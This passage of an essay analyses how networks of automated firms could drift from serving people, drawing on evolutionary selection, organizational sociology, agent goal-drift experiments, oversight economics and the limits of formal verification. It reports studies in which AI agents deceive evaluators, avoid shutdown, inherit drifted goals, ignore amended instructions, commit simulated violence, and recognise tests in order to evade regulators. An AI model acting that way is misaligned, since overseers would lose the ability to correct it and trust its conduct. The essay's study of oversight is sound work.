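Some philosophers think the comparison with natural selection is misleading. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety has argued that competition will give AI systems the drives of evolved animals, such as self-preservation and dominance. Boudry and Friederich answer in *The Selfish Machine?* that this doesn't follow. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry agrees that selection is a proven way of producing selfish creatures, in computers as in nature. But he thinks the outcome depends on who does the selecting. People bred dogs to be friendly and obedient, and according to *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, the Foresight Institute's summary of a talk by Boudry, they could shape AI the same way even in a highly competitive race.

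Heylighen (2026) makes a related argument in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. People choose technologies that are useful to them, so chatbots have faced pressure to please their users, and their typical fault is flattery. Living things have to maintain themselves or die, and that need made animals selfish. AI doesn't have to maintain itself, because data center staff take care of its components and power supply.

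This describes present-day AI well, and it explains why Anthropic's shopkeeper gave so many discounts. But a self-perpetuating economy would make its own components and maintain its own power supply, which is the difference Heylighen considers decisive. It would do this even if no single AI system in it wanted to survive.

Breeding AI for usefulness also does not determine whom it serves. At present, people at AI companies decide which models to release, and people at other companies decide which to buy. Once automated firms choose their own AI, a firm might run each of several models in a few branches for a month, then keep the one that earns the most. This is still domestication, since the firm is using foresight to choose traits for a purpose, but the AI it produces could be docile toward the firm rather than toward people.

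Selection would then act on the firms' own choices. A firm that chose its AI for kindness to people would grow more slowly than one that chose for earnings, if kindness cost anything in proportion to the firm's size. Boudry's argument is about whether AI systems will become selfish or hungry for power. A network of firms could stop paying people without any AI having either trait, because selection acts on the payout policy.

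Breeders get what they test for, which may not be what they wanted. Those who chose pugs for their flat faces produced dogs that struggle to breathe. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulated this problem for AI. Each model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has a score on an alignment test and a true value to the world. Models that score well contribute more to the next generation. Deceptive beliefs score well but do harm. When scores had no relation to true value, deceptive beliefs grew from about 25% to 35% of all beliefs. When scores matched true value perfectly, deceptive beliefs disappeared. In another version, one in ten beliefs came from a deceptive group at the start, and selection on test scores raised the deceptive proportion to about 32%.

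People could still select which AIs spread, as breeders do with animals, even in a largely automated economy. A licensing authority could set tests that every firm's AI had to pass, so no firm would lose ground to its rivals by complying. The authority would have to keep improving the tests, since deception in Eicher's simulations fell significantly only when the tests kept changing and the evaluators kept getting better at recognizing true value.

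## How organizations lose their original purpose

A firm can keep its name and charter while its everyday decisions slowly change until it no longer serves people. This can happen to a monopoly as easily as to a firm with competitors. In the Price equation, it belongs to the second term, which covers change within firms. Sociologists have studied such changes in political parties, government agencies and charities for more than a century. Those organizations all had human staff, so some of the explanations may not fit automated firms, and others may fit them better.

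### Leaders, rules, allies and imitation

Robert Michels, a German-born sociologist, wanted to know why a few people ended up running parties that stood for democracy. His main example, in *Political Parties* (1911), was Germany's Social Democratic Party. A party of that size needs full-time officials, and as they learn to manage its money, newspapers and procedures, the members soon come to depend on them. Many of the officials had been manual workers and did not want to return to the factory. A failed uprising could have destroyed the party and their jobs, so they grew cautious and gradually came to care more about keeping the party going than about the revolution.

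In 1940, Robert Merton explained how officials can come to defeat the purpose of their own rules without being selfish. They learn to follow rules because the rules usually serve a purpose. Training and promotion reinforce the habit, and eventually they follow the rules even where doing so defeats that purpose. Merton called this the displacement of goals. His example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who piloted Richard Byrd's flight over the South Pole. American officials refused to make Balchen a citizen because his time in Antarctica with Byrd's American expedition had interrupted the five years of continuous residence he needed.

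Philip Selznick found that an organization can lose its purpose because of outside groups whose support it needs. The US government created the Tennessee Valley Authority in 1933 to build dams and develop a poor region. The Authority needed local support, so it ran its farm program through the state agricultural colleges, which were close to the wealthier farmers. These allies protected it politically and gained influence over its policies. Selznick's 1949 study showed that the Authority sided with them against other federal agencies that were trying to help poor farmers.

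In 1983 Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organizations in the same field become so similar. Sometimes a government or a large customer requires it. Professionals from the same schools also bring the same ideas, and managers who don't know what works copy an organization that looks successful. In one example, a public television station reorganized into divisions, like a large corporation. Its executives wanted to impress the companies they dealt with, though they doubted the new structure was more efficient, and it duplicated some services.

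An organization can also lose its purpose by achieving it. President Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to defeat polio, and it later took the name of its fundraising campaign, the March of Dimes. It paid for Jonas Salk's vaccine, which proved effective in a huge trial in 1954. The foundation still had a national network of volunteers and was good at raising money, but polio was disappearing. In 1958 it turned to birth defects and arthritis, and it has since concentrated on the health of mothers and babies.

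Michels would probably have seen this as officials protecting their jobs. But the foundation announced the change, and donors who disliked it could stop giving. Unless its charter had an expiry date, an automated firm that had achieved its original goal might also look for a new goal, and it might have no donors to persuade.

### Changing an institution with or without changing its rules

In *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, Mahoney and Thelen classify changes by what happens to the rules. They use "displacement" to mean replacing one set of rules with another, which is different from Merton's displacement of goals.

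| Kind of change | What happens to the rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | New rules replace the old ones | In China, market institutions slowly overtook state-controlled ones as more people switched to them |
| Layering | New rules join the old ones | European conservatives couldn't dismantle public pensions, but they added voluntary private pensions alongside them |
| Conversion | The rules stay, but people apply them in a new way | New leaders turned the YMCA from a mainly religious mission to broader community work |
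| Drift | The rules stay, but circumstances change their effect | Japan's ruling party left parliamentary seats in the countryside while voters moved to the cities |

Institutional drift, broadly defined, is a change in what an institution does while its written purpose and rules stay the same. It includes both conversion and the narrower process that Mahoney and Thelen call "drift".

The narrower kind is the easiest to overlook. Most scholars of the American welfare state thought it had survived the conservative attacks of the 1980s and 1990s because Congress had repealed so little of it. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, argued that they should have been studying the effects of the rules instead of the rules themselves. A minor clause in a 1974 law on employee benefits exempted health plans from state regulation if employers paid the medical bills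 directly. Companies rushed to set up such plans, which pooled risks only among their own workers. To keep the exemption, they then only had to block amendments to the clause.

Between 1979 and 1998, the share of workers with health insurance from their own employer fell from 66% to 54%. Among the lowest-paid fifth, it fell from almost 42% to just over 26%. Government regulation of private plans changed relatively little in that time. Hacker describes the decline as a mixture of drift and conversion, since employers also used the freedom the law gave them to offer less.

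People who benefit from policy drift can get what they want by doing nothing, and opponents have trouble explaining what went wrong. Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, point out that critics have to compare the actual outcome with what would have happened if somebody had updated the policy. Drift can also make a program more generous, as it did with federal disability insurance. The people it hurts tend to form new groups and look for ways around the old policy. Automatic updating can prevent some drift. For example, a minimum wage that rises with inflation keeps its value while legislators argue.

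### A firm that sells cheap medicine

Suppose a regional government sets up an automated firm to supply everyone in the region with cheap medicine. The charter limits prices to 10% above cost. Each of the four kinds of change could leave the region without cheap medicine.

| Kind of change | What happens | Charter | Code | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | The owners replace the charter with one that has no price limit | Rewritten | New pricing rule | Higher profit on each sale |
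| Layering | The board adds a clause permitting exports, which grow to 80% of sales | One extra clause | New export software | Exports crowd out local sales |
| Conversion | The AI managers start to count other firms as part of "everyone in the region" and sell most of the output to them | No trace | No trace if the new reading is in the model's weights or memory | Different customers |
| Drift | The firm carries on as before while local people lose their wages | No trace | No trace | Falling sales, with no explanation |

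Displacement would be easy to spot in this form. It would be harder to spot if the firm left its charter alone, opened a sister company with no price limit, and moved its factories there one at a time. The accounts would show the transfers, but only to someone who read both companies' books.

Layering isn't necessarily bad, since profits from exports could pay for even cheaper medicine at home. It becomes harmful if the factories run at full capacity and fill foreign orders first.

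A firm can drift from its purpose without changing its prices. Suppose it makes a course of antibiotics for $5 and sells it for $5.50, which is affordable for a patient who earns $100 a day. If other automated firms then put the patient out of work and their income falls to $6 a day, the same medicine costs nearly a day's income. An auditor would still find every price within the limit, and falling sales might even suggest that people were getting healthier. Only someone who looked at the patients would discover the problem.

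The government could have indexed the price to local incomes instead of costs. But then it would have had to pay the difference whenever the price fell below cost. Indexing also works only for changes the charter's drafters anticipated, and they might not have expected wages to disappear.

A natural precaution would be to lock the charter and require the AI to follow it to the letter. Hacker expects drift in institutions like that, where rules are hard to change and leave little room for interpretation. Mahoney and Thelen, who adapted a later version of his scheme, instead expect layering, because defenders of the old rules often can't stop others from adding new ones. If the medicine firm's lock also blocked new clauses and new lines of business, layering would be impossible, but drift could still occur. The strictest charter would therefore be the most exposed to drift, the kind of change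 that leaves the least evidence inside the firm.

### When the staff are AI systems

Michels's explanation seems weaker for AI managers, which have no wages to lose and no factory job to return to. Some models have avoided shutdown in tests, but mostly to finish a task. Merton's explanation might apply more strongly, because developers train models by rewarding behavior they can measure. A model may therefore learn to treat the measure as the goal, as Merton's officials did with rules.

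Selznick's explanation is that an organization makes concessions to whoever can help or harm it, regardless of who its staff are. A medicine firm in a self-perpetuating economy would need its power company and chip supplier more than it needed patients. Firms might also imitate each other almost automatically, since many would run the same model.

Fixed weights would remove one common cause of change, which is new staff bringing different ideas. The medicine firm could keep its original model and, twenty years later, have it decide a sample of that year's cases. If the original model chose to sell to patients where the current managers sold to chip factories, the owners would have good evidence of conversion. A charity founded in 1938 can't run this test with its founders. But the test wouldn't detect drift in the narrower sense, because the original model would also charge $5.50.

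But few firms would want to freeze everything for twenty years. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, lists four ways an agent that modifies itself can become less safe: changes to its weights, memory, tools and workflow. For example, when models train themselves, they tend to refuse fewer harmful requests.

Memory can have this effect even if the weights never change. In one test in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), several models did nothing unsafe without a memory, but some unsafe behavior appeared once they could draw on records of past successes and failures. In a customer-service scenario, a specific incident could set off the change abruptly. An inspector who visited once a year might find nothing wrong and then miss a sudden change between visits. Dividing the work among several agents adds another risk, since ethical constraints can get lost between them.

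Small losses in safety compliance could compound when AI systems write their own successors. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calculates that if each generation follows safety rules 1% less than the last, compliance falls by 40% after 50 generations. The 1% rate is hypothetical, and the calculation assumes that nobody repairs the losses. If people also restored 5% of the missing compliance in each generation, compliance would level off at about 83%.

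### Experiments on agents that run for a long time

In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues told AI agents in a stock-trading simulation to maximize a hedge fund's profits while news and messages pressed them to reduce emissions instead. They measured goal drift on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 meant all the money was in stocks that served the wrong goal. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), which introduced the simulation, every agent tended to drift more under such pressure. By 2026 most models had improved. All but the oldest, GPT-4o-mini, kept to the goal for 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations.

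Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over the fund after GPT-4o-mini had drifted from the goal. The newer models could see its record and managed the fund for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further from the goal. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently recovered. In a longer variant where the goal changed partway through, most models put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones they had inherited.

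Every time an automated firm upgraded its AI and kept its files, the new AI would inherit the firm's existing records. Even exact records can preserve mistakes along with the firm's purpose.

They can also keep pursuing a purpose that the owners have abandoned. In another test, each model managed the fund for profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers rewrote its instructions to make lower emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. If owners amended a firm's charter, the firm might keep following the old one.

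Each trading experiment had only ten runs, and all the models are now at least a year old. When Menon and colleagues repeated the takeover experiment in a simulated emergency room, the effect of an inherited record depended heavily on the setting.

*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) describes a larger experiment, in which 1,200 AI personas with values taken from a worldwide survey discussed subjects such as retirement ages and automation in shops. Over about 4,000 conversations, only 2% to 7% of the personas drifted substantially, but more than half had failed to express their assigned values from the start.

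With two personas in each conversation, each persona took part in fewer than seven, which gives values little time to change. Playing a person with certain values also differs from running a firm. Still, the result suggests that owners could easily mistake an original misunderstanding for drift. If the medicine firm's AI never understood the charter as its authors did, restoring the original model wouldn't fix the problem.

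The most detailed evidence on whole societies of agents comes from a company called Emergence AI. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five simulated towns for 15 days, with ten agents in each. The towns differed only in the agents' underlying models. Agents in every town had the same roles, resources and rules, including bans on theft, violence and arson. They could change the rules if 70% of voters agreed, and they died if they ran out of energy.

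| Model | Agents alive after 15 days | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | No crimes; 58 proposals, with 98% of votes in favor |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Crimes accumulated steadily throughout |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Violence and arson; everyone was dead within four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few crimes, but no votes and little coordination |
| A mixture of all four | 3 | Crimes rose quickly, then leveled off |

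Some agents behaved differently in the mixed town than when every agent ran the same model. Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's alignment depends partly on the population around it. If so, a medicine firm might change its conduct because its trading partners had changed theirs, even if its own model stayed the same. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, describes a related result in which small groups of committed agents overturned conventions that the others had established.

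It is harder to say whether norms changed in the mixed town. Crime may have leveled off because the agents learned restraint, or because seven of the ten died. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) argues more generally that researchers also need to measure what agents expect of each other, because different causes can produce the same behavior. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and saw the same broad pattern, but the detailed figures come from one run of each.

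These experiments show that goals and conduct can change quickly, and that newer models can resist some of the pressure. But none of them lasted longer than a few weeks or let agents design their successors over many generations, so we can't use them to predict how a firm would behave after thirty years.

### The maintenance frontier

Even if AI systems drift only slightly, people have to notice and correct it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that alignment is a matter of continual maintenance and that it decays unless oversight grows with automation. In their model, alignment τ is a number between 0 and 1, and it changes at the rate

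dτ/dt = (1 − τ)T − ητΔm

Here T is the share of human time that goes into steering and checking AI. The measurability gap, Δm, is the share of tasks that AI can do more cheaply than people, minus the share whose results people can afford to check. If AI can do 70% of tasks and people can check 40%, the gap is 0.3. A negative gap counts as zero. The constant η sets how strong a drift a given gap causes.

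The first term represents repair, which slows down as alignment approaches 1 because there is less left to fix. The second represents decay. With a constant gap and constant oversight, the two balance when

τ = T ÷ (T + ηΔm)

On a graph of alignment against the gap, this is a falling curve, which Catalini and colleagues call the maintenance frontier. Below the curve, alignment improves. Above it, drift outpaces repair and alignment falls. More oversight raises the curve. With η set to 1 for simplicity, alignment settles at these levels:

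| Measurability gap | 10% of human time on oversight | 50% of human time on oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.38 |

To hold alignment at 0.8, oversight has to be four times the gap. A gap of 0.25 would therefore take up all the time people have. If the gap were larger, people would have to make checking take less time or make AI less prone to drift.

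Catalini and colleagues expect a widening gap between what AI can do and what people can check. More computing power lets AI do more tasks, while AI is also taking over the routine work that gives people the experience they need to check results. Checking also costs more when it takes longer to find out whether a result was good. At the medicine firm, somebody could confirm a delivery within a day but might need years to find out whether the region was healthier.

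Firms could use AI to check AI, which would be much cheaper. In Catalini and colleagues' model, this is a trap because a checker built like the system it checks will probably share its blind spots. More of the work would appear to pass inspection while alignment fell faster. They prefer to make firms liable for damage, so that firms spend more on checking, and to train human experts on simulated cases. They also suggest limiting how much AI labor a firm may use based on how much of its output people can verify. At an alignment of 0.9, a firm whose overseers could check 80% of the work could use two and a half times as much AI labor as one whose overseers could check only half.

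The central claim depends on the decay term η, which Catalini and colleagues assume rather than estimate from data. Their equation allows a system to stay aligned without oversight only if η is zero. Alignment settles at the same level wherever it starts, so a perfectly aligned model with fixed weights would eventually be no better than one that started out badly aligned. The trading experiment suggests that this is too pessimistic in some conditions and reasonable in others, since most models held their goal for 30 steps under pressure but many lost it after inheriting a bad record.

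The gap is also a crude measure. Suppose AI can do half of all tasks and people can check only the other half. The gap is then zero and the equation predicts perfect alignment, even though nobody can check any of the automated work. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the real danger is in tasks that AI can do and people can't check, but their equation for alignment uses only the difference between the share of tasks AI can do and the share people can check.

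The model also doesn't separate how much inspectors check from whether they check the right thing. Human inspectors could verify every sale the medicine firm made, find each one at or below $5.50, and report that the firm was following its charter. They would miss the drift unless someone asked whether $5.50 was still cheap.

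## Why a full formal guarantee is out of reach

The medicine firm's inspectors could check only past sales. A government might prefer proof, before the firm opened, that it would never deprive the region of cheap medicine. Engineers can prove similar guarantees for some software. Nobody knows how to do this for an economy of automated firms, and some of the obstacles would remain no matter how good AI became.

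### A model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) sets out what a formal guarantee requires. A world model describes mathematically how a system's actions affect everything around it. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it won't.

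For the medicine firm, the model would have to cover factories, suppliers, diseases and patients' incomes. The specification might be that the chance of antibiotics costing more than a day's income at any point in a decade stays below one in a thousand. The verifier would have to show that this held for everything the firm's software might do.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't give this much confidence. They compare AI to bridges. In the 1870s, about a quarter of bridges collapsed within a decade. Once engineers had a deeper theory of why bridges stand up, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade.

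An exact model can yield strong results. Kantorovich's theorem, for example, gives an exact test of whether a production plan can be improved, but only for a fixed list of goods and processes.

### What researchers have verified

Formal verification has had its best results so far in software. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* cites a program run by DARPA, the US defense research agency. The program's formally verified components, including seL4, the small core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. But the effort of writing such proofs has tended to grow steeply with the size of the system.

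Ammann directs a £59 million program that Dalrymple used to lead at ARIA, a British government research agency. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes the original aim, a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI systems within agreed limits on tasks such as balancing electricity grids. A year later, the program stopped funding specialized AI and put the money into tools for writing and checking proofs, because general AI models were improving faster than its planners had expected. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) gives a verified firewall as Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration. By May 2026 the program's initial focus was cybersecurity, and Ammann thought a timely international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely.

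The work on world models is still mostly theoretical. In *Alignment with Awakening*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Dalrymple expected useful tools for systems such as supply chains and power grids at the end of 2027. For macroeconomic models, Ammann suggests that researchers may have to verify consistency instead of correctness. This would be useful, but a consistent model can still be wrong.

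Dalrymple also estimated that 5% to 12% of GDP comes from tasks that people could specify precisely enough to allow only one right answer. An untrusted AI could do these tasks safely because it could not hide anything in its answer. The estimate is rough, but even the top of the range leaves out 88% of the economy.

### An aircraft, a power grid and a stock exchange

How well engineers can model a system depends largely on whether anything in it reacts to how they control it. The air around an aircraft obeys known equations and doesn't change its behavior because of a new safety rule. This makes a flight controller, the software that moves an aircraft's control surfaces, comparatively easy to model. Dalrymple and colleagues give it as a case where engineers can write the model by hand. The specification is also short, mostly limits on speed and angle. The weak point is the people on board.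 Boeing assumed that pilots of the 737 MAX would correct a malfunction in one automatic system within seconds. On two flights, in 2018 and 2019, the pilots didn't, and the crashes killed 346 people.

An electricity grid is harder to model. Its physics is well understood, and one main requirement, keeping the frequency close to 50 or 60 hertz, is easy to write down. But Ammann warns that directly proving that a neural network would keep a grid stable may be intractable. The program aims to use certificates instead. One kind is a quantity that always falls as the grid returns to balance, like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. AI would do the hard part, finding the certificate, and much simpler software could check it.

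Such a certificate wouldn't cover the companies that sell the power. During California's electricity crisis in 2000 and 2001, Enron's traders devised a scheme to get paid for relieving congestion on power lines without relieving any.

On a stock exchange, nearly everything that matters depends on how traders behave. Engineers could prove that the exchange's software always fills the best-priced orders first, but they would still know little about where prices will go. Trading algorithms can even learn to collude when they can't observe each other's trades directly, according to research that Hadfield and Koh review.

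Safety rules can also change what traders do. In January 2016, China began halting trading for 15 minutes whenever a leading share index fell 5%, and for the rest of the day if it fell 7%. Traders apparently rushed to sell before the halts, and the rule closed the market early on two of its first four days. Regulators then suspended it.

### Firms that react to the rules

The economist Robert Lucas described this problem in 1976. Data from earlier decades suggested that governments could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. But when governments relied on this pattern, people came to expect inflation and asked for higher wages, and the pattern broke down. The Lucas critique is that a model based on past behavior can fail when somebody uses it to set policy, because people adapt to the policy. In a similar example from Dalrymple and colleagues, a self-driving car's safety record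 might stop being a good guide to its future safety if human drivers became more aggressive around such cars as they got used to them.

Automated firms could adapt much faster than people, perhaps responding overnight to a new tax that would take human managers months to deal with.

Lucas's remedy was to build models from things a policy doesn't change, such as people's tastes and the available technology, and to work out how people would respond to each policy. For automated firms, the AI systems' goals would take the place of tastes. Hadfield and Koh point out that developers often can't be sure what those goals are, and that small differences in how agents behave can have much larger effects once the agents respond to each other.

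Unlike Lucas, regulators could run copies of the firms' actual software under a proposed rule before adopting it. But the software might recognize the test, as Claude Fable 5.2 did with the vending test, and firms could update their software once the rule took effect.

New products are a separate problem, because a model can't include a good that nobody has thought of. With 1,000 goods, as in Hordijk and Kauffman's simulated economies, there are about 42 billion ways to combine up to four different goods. A regulator could perhaps list them all, but it wouldn't know which combinations would be useful or how they would affect farmland.

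Firms might also study the regulator's model to find its mistakes. Volkswagen programmed millions of diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and to control their exhaust fully only during the tests. An automated firm with a copy of the regulator's model could search it for harmful actions that it wrongly classifies as safe. The regulator could try to predict this search, the firm could try to predict the regulator's prediction, and so on. Game theorists usually cut off this regress by looking for an equilibrium, in which everyone has predicted everyone else correctly, but real firms may never reach one.

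### Writing down what people want

Even with a good enough model, the verifier would still need a specification, and people disagree about what an economy should do. List and Pettit showed how hard it is to combine people's views into a consistent whole, even when each person's views are consistent. Ammann lists this as an open problem for the ARIA program, including how much risk different groups would accept.

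A target that everyone accepts can still lead to bad results once firms aim for it. Dalrymple and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The medicine firm's charter limits prices to 10% above cost. The firm can therefore earn at most 50 cents on a course of antibiotics that costs $5 to make, but it can earn $2 if it lets the cost rise to $20. A verifier could prove that the firm always obeyed its charter even as the price rose from $5.50 to $22.

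Disagreement about what to specify matters less for the worst outcomes. Nearly everyone would accept a specification that the air must stay breathable, and oxygen is easy to measure. It's much harder to specify an economy that serves people well. But even to guarantee breathable air, the verifier would need a model of every firm that could affect it.

### The limits of checking

In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) applies this result to a gatekeeper that reads programs before they run. Suppose an automated firm's software must never empty the fund that pays its shareholders. A program could search for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and empty the fund if it found one. This program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture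 is true, which nobody has proved.

A gatekeeper can catch every violation of such a ban by watching long enough. But Pérez-Acle proves that no set of rules whose verdicts a machine can check will approve every safe program without also approving an unsafe one. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows a related limit. Regardless of computing power, some true statements about safety contain too much information for a given set of axioms to prove.

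These results are about the worst case, and ordinary programs are much easier to check. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe, and running each for 128 steps caught all the programs known to be unsafe. Other programs were written to defeat a particular checker by running it on their own code and then doing the opposite of what it predicted. Seven quick checkers failed against every such program, and the only checker that succeeded had to run the program for the whole time allowed.

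An economy might produce programs that defeat the checker even if nobody set out to write them. If following a safety rule costs money, firms whose software happens to break the rule but still pass the check will grow faster than the others, and their software will spread.

One way around the theorem is to approve only programs that are easy to prove safe. Linux does this with small programs that extend its core, and rejects some safe ones as a result. This approach can reject a larger share of safe programs as they become more complex. In Pérez-Acle's smallest models, which had three internal states, a crude rule approved 72% of the safe ones, but it approved only 47% of those with five states.

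Real computers have limited memory, so in principle a verifier could check every state an AI agent might reach. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, show why this rarely helps. If an agent remembers its last 100 results, each a whole number from 0 to 7, a verifier that could only observe the agent's responses might have to check about 2 × 10⁹⁰ situations. Reading the agent's code doesn't remove the difficulty, because the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. They also show that agents proved safe individually can be unsafe together.

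To prove that food would stay affordable after a new rule, a verifier might also need to calculate the prices the rule would lead to. *Constant Inapproximability for Fisher Markets* (Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues, 2026) covers markets where buyers have fixed budgets and the benefit from each extra unit of a good falls in steps as they get more of it. It proves that finding prices at which supply and demand match to within about 9% for every good is PPAD-complete. PPAD-complete problems always have a solution, but nobody knows a fast way to find one. If the benefit from each good never tapers off, computers can find the prices quickly. Checking proposed prices is quick in either case.

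Garg and Vazirani found the same kind of difficulty when firms make the goods (*On Computability of Equilibria in Markets with Production*, 2013). The problem becomes manageable if the number of goods is fixed, but automated firms would keep adding new ones.

These results also cast doubt on the prediction itself. If no computer can find the equilibrium prices in a reasonable time, the firms may not find them by trading either. The verifier would then have to follow how prices moved, including any swings like those of Alexander's steel and robot companies.

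### Which obstacles better AI could remove

AI has become very good at finding proofs. In September 2026 it solved the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported. In November, Anthropic's Claude proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the famous P versus NP problem, and OpenAI published its own proof less than four hours later. Claude's proof came with 73,000 lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. But 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) points out that Lean can't check whether the theorem in the code is the one the mathematicians meant. Similarly, AI could check every step of a proof about an economy, from the model to the conclusion, but people would still have to judge whether the model and the specification were right.

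AI might also find faster ways to calculate. According to Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026), OpenAI said in October that its models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how slow certain calculations must be. Computers could find market prices quickly if they could quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Whether they can is the P versus NP question, which was still open in late November, according to The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026).

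| Obstacle | Could better AI remove it? |
|---|---|
| Experts take too long to write proofs | Yes, and it is already doing so |
| Market prices are hard to compute | Only if a fast method exists, which nobody has ruled out |
| No checker can approve every safe program | No, but firms could use only programs that a checker can approve |
| Nobody can list future inventions | No, because better AI would also invent more |
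| Firms adapt to the regulator's model | No, because the firms would have better AI too |
| People disagree about what they want | No, though it could help them find compromises |

### Cautious models

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model, and reply that a model doesn't need to be exact as long as it errs on the side of caution. It can include everything a person might do, rather than predict what they will do, and the verifier can require the system to be safe in every case. Dalrymple stresses that such a model is not a simulator. It might support a proof that the chance of three hurricanes at once is below 1%, even though it couldn't forecast the weather fifteen years ahead.

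This works well on a road. Suppose one car follows another at 30 meters per second and both can brake equally hard. If the car behind starts braking within half a second of the car in front, a gap of 15 meters is enough to prevent a collision, whatever the driver in front intends.

An economy offers fewer limits of this kind. A cautious model would have to allow firms to buy any land for sale and to switch factories from one product to another. Some of the futures it allowed would have no farms, so the verifier couldn't prove that people would have food. Physics sets limits that hold whatever firms invent, but they are very loose. A network that ran on sunlight couldn't use more than reaches the Earth, which is thousands of times as much energy as people use now.

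The model can also include a chance that it is wrong. If that chance is at most ε in each step, a plan that is safe in the model for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one step a day for ten years, this lower bound is 99.6% if ε is one in a million, 69% if it is one in ten thousand, and less than 3% if it is one in a thousand.

Engineers can estimate ε for an aircraft from millions of flights through the same kind of air, but for an economy they would have to estimate it from a period before firms had adapted to the rules or invented their next products. A safety claim about a network of automated firms might therefore be out of date within weeks. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that learn to predict their surroundings, recommends that safety claims state the conditions, time span and version that researchers tested.

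Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI can reliably carry out dangerous plans, then a sufficiently accurate model of the world must be possible. This is a good answer when the danger comes from one AI system with a plan, but it is much weaker for a network of firms, which could use up the farmland without any of them planning or predicting it.

Their last reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. This is right, and it is a reason to change the economy so that safety depends on fewer assumptions. For example, if firms couldn't buy a stretch of farmland, a verifier wouldn't have to predict what they would do with it.

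## Limited guarantees that need no exact model

A law that bars firms from buying a stretch of farmland protects that land whatever the firms invent, provided the land registry refuses the sale and the police enforce the refusal. This kind of limited guarantee rules out one outcome, or limits its probability, under a few stated assumptions, without requiring anyone to predict what the firms will do next.

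Five safeguards could offer limited guarantees for a network of automated firms without an exact model of it. Governments could limit something every firm needs, keep an essential input under human control, act early enough to leave a safety margin, audit firms at random, or build legal institutions that hold firms accountable to people. Each would leave most of what people want from an economy unprotected.

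### Limits at points every firm must pass

Automated firms need electricity and computer chips, and at present they get paid through banks or similar services. A government that controls access to one of these can limit the firms without knowing what any of them is planning. For example, if a grid operator sells automated firms at most 10% of a country's electricity, the other 90% remains available to everyone else, however many firms open.

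The cap on electricity protects only people's electricity supply. If firms got 20% more output from each unit of electricity every year, they would produce about six times as much after ten years under the same cap. People would still have their electricity, but the firms could use the extra output to buy land or water, which would need separate limits.

A cap also assumes that firms have no other source and that somebody will refuse to supply them beyond the limit. The grid operator couldn't limit firms that generated their own power unless the law counted that power too. The cap may be more likely to fail politically, because the firms could offer something attractive each year in exchange for a slightly higher limit. A 10% cap that rises each year by a tenth of its current level reaches 26% after ten years.

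Possible control points differ in how quickly they work. Cutting off electricity stops a data center as soon as its backup supply runs out. Cutting off new chips leaves the old ones running, so if chips last five years, a network would lose only about a fifth of its computing power each year. Blocking payments is quick but probably the weakest measure, since the firms could keep accounts with one another in another unit. The block would still cut them off from human suppliers who accept only dollars.

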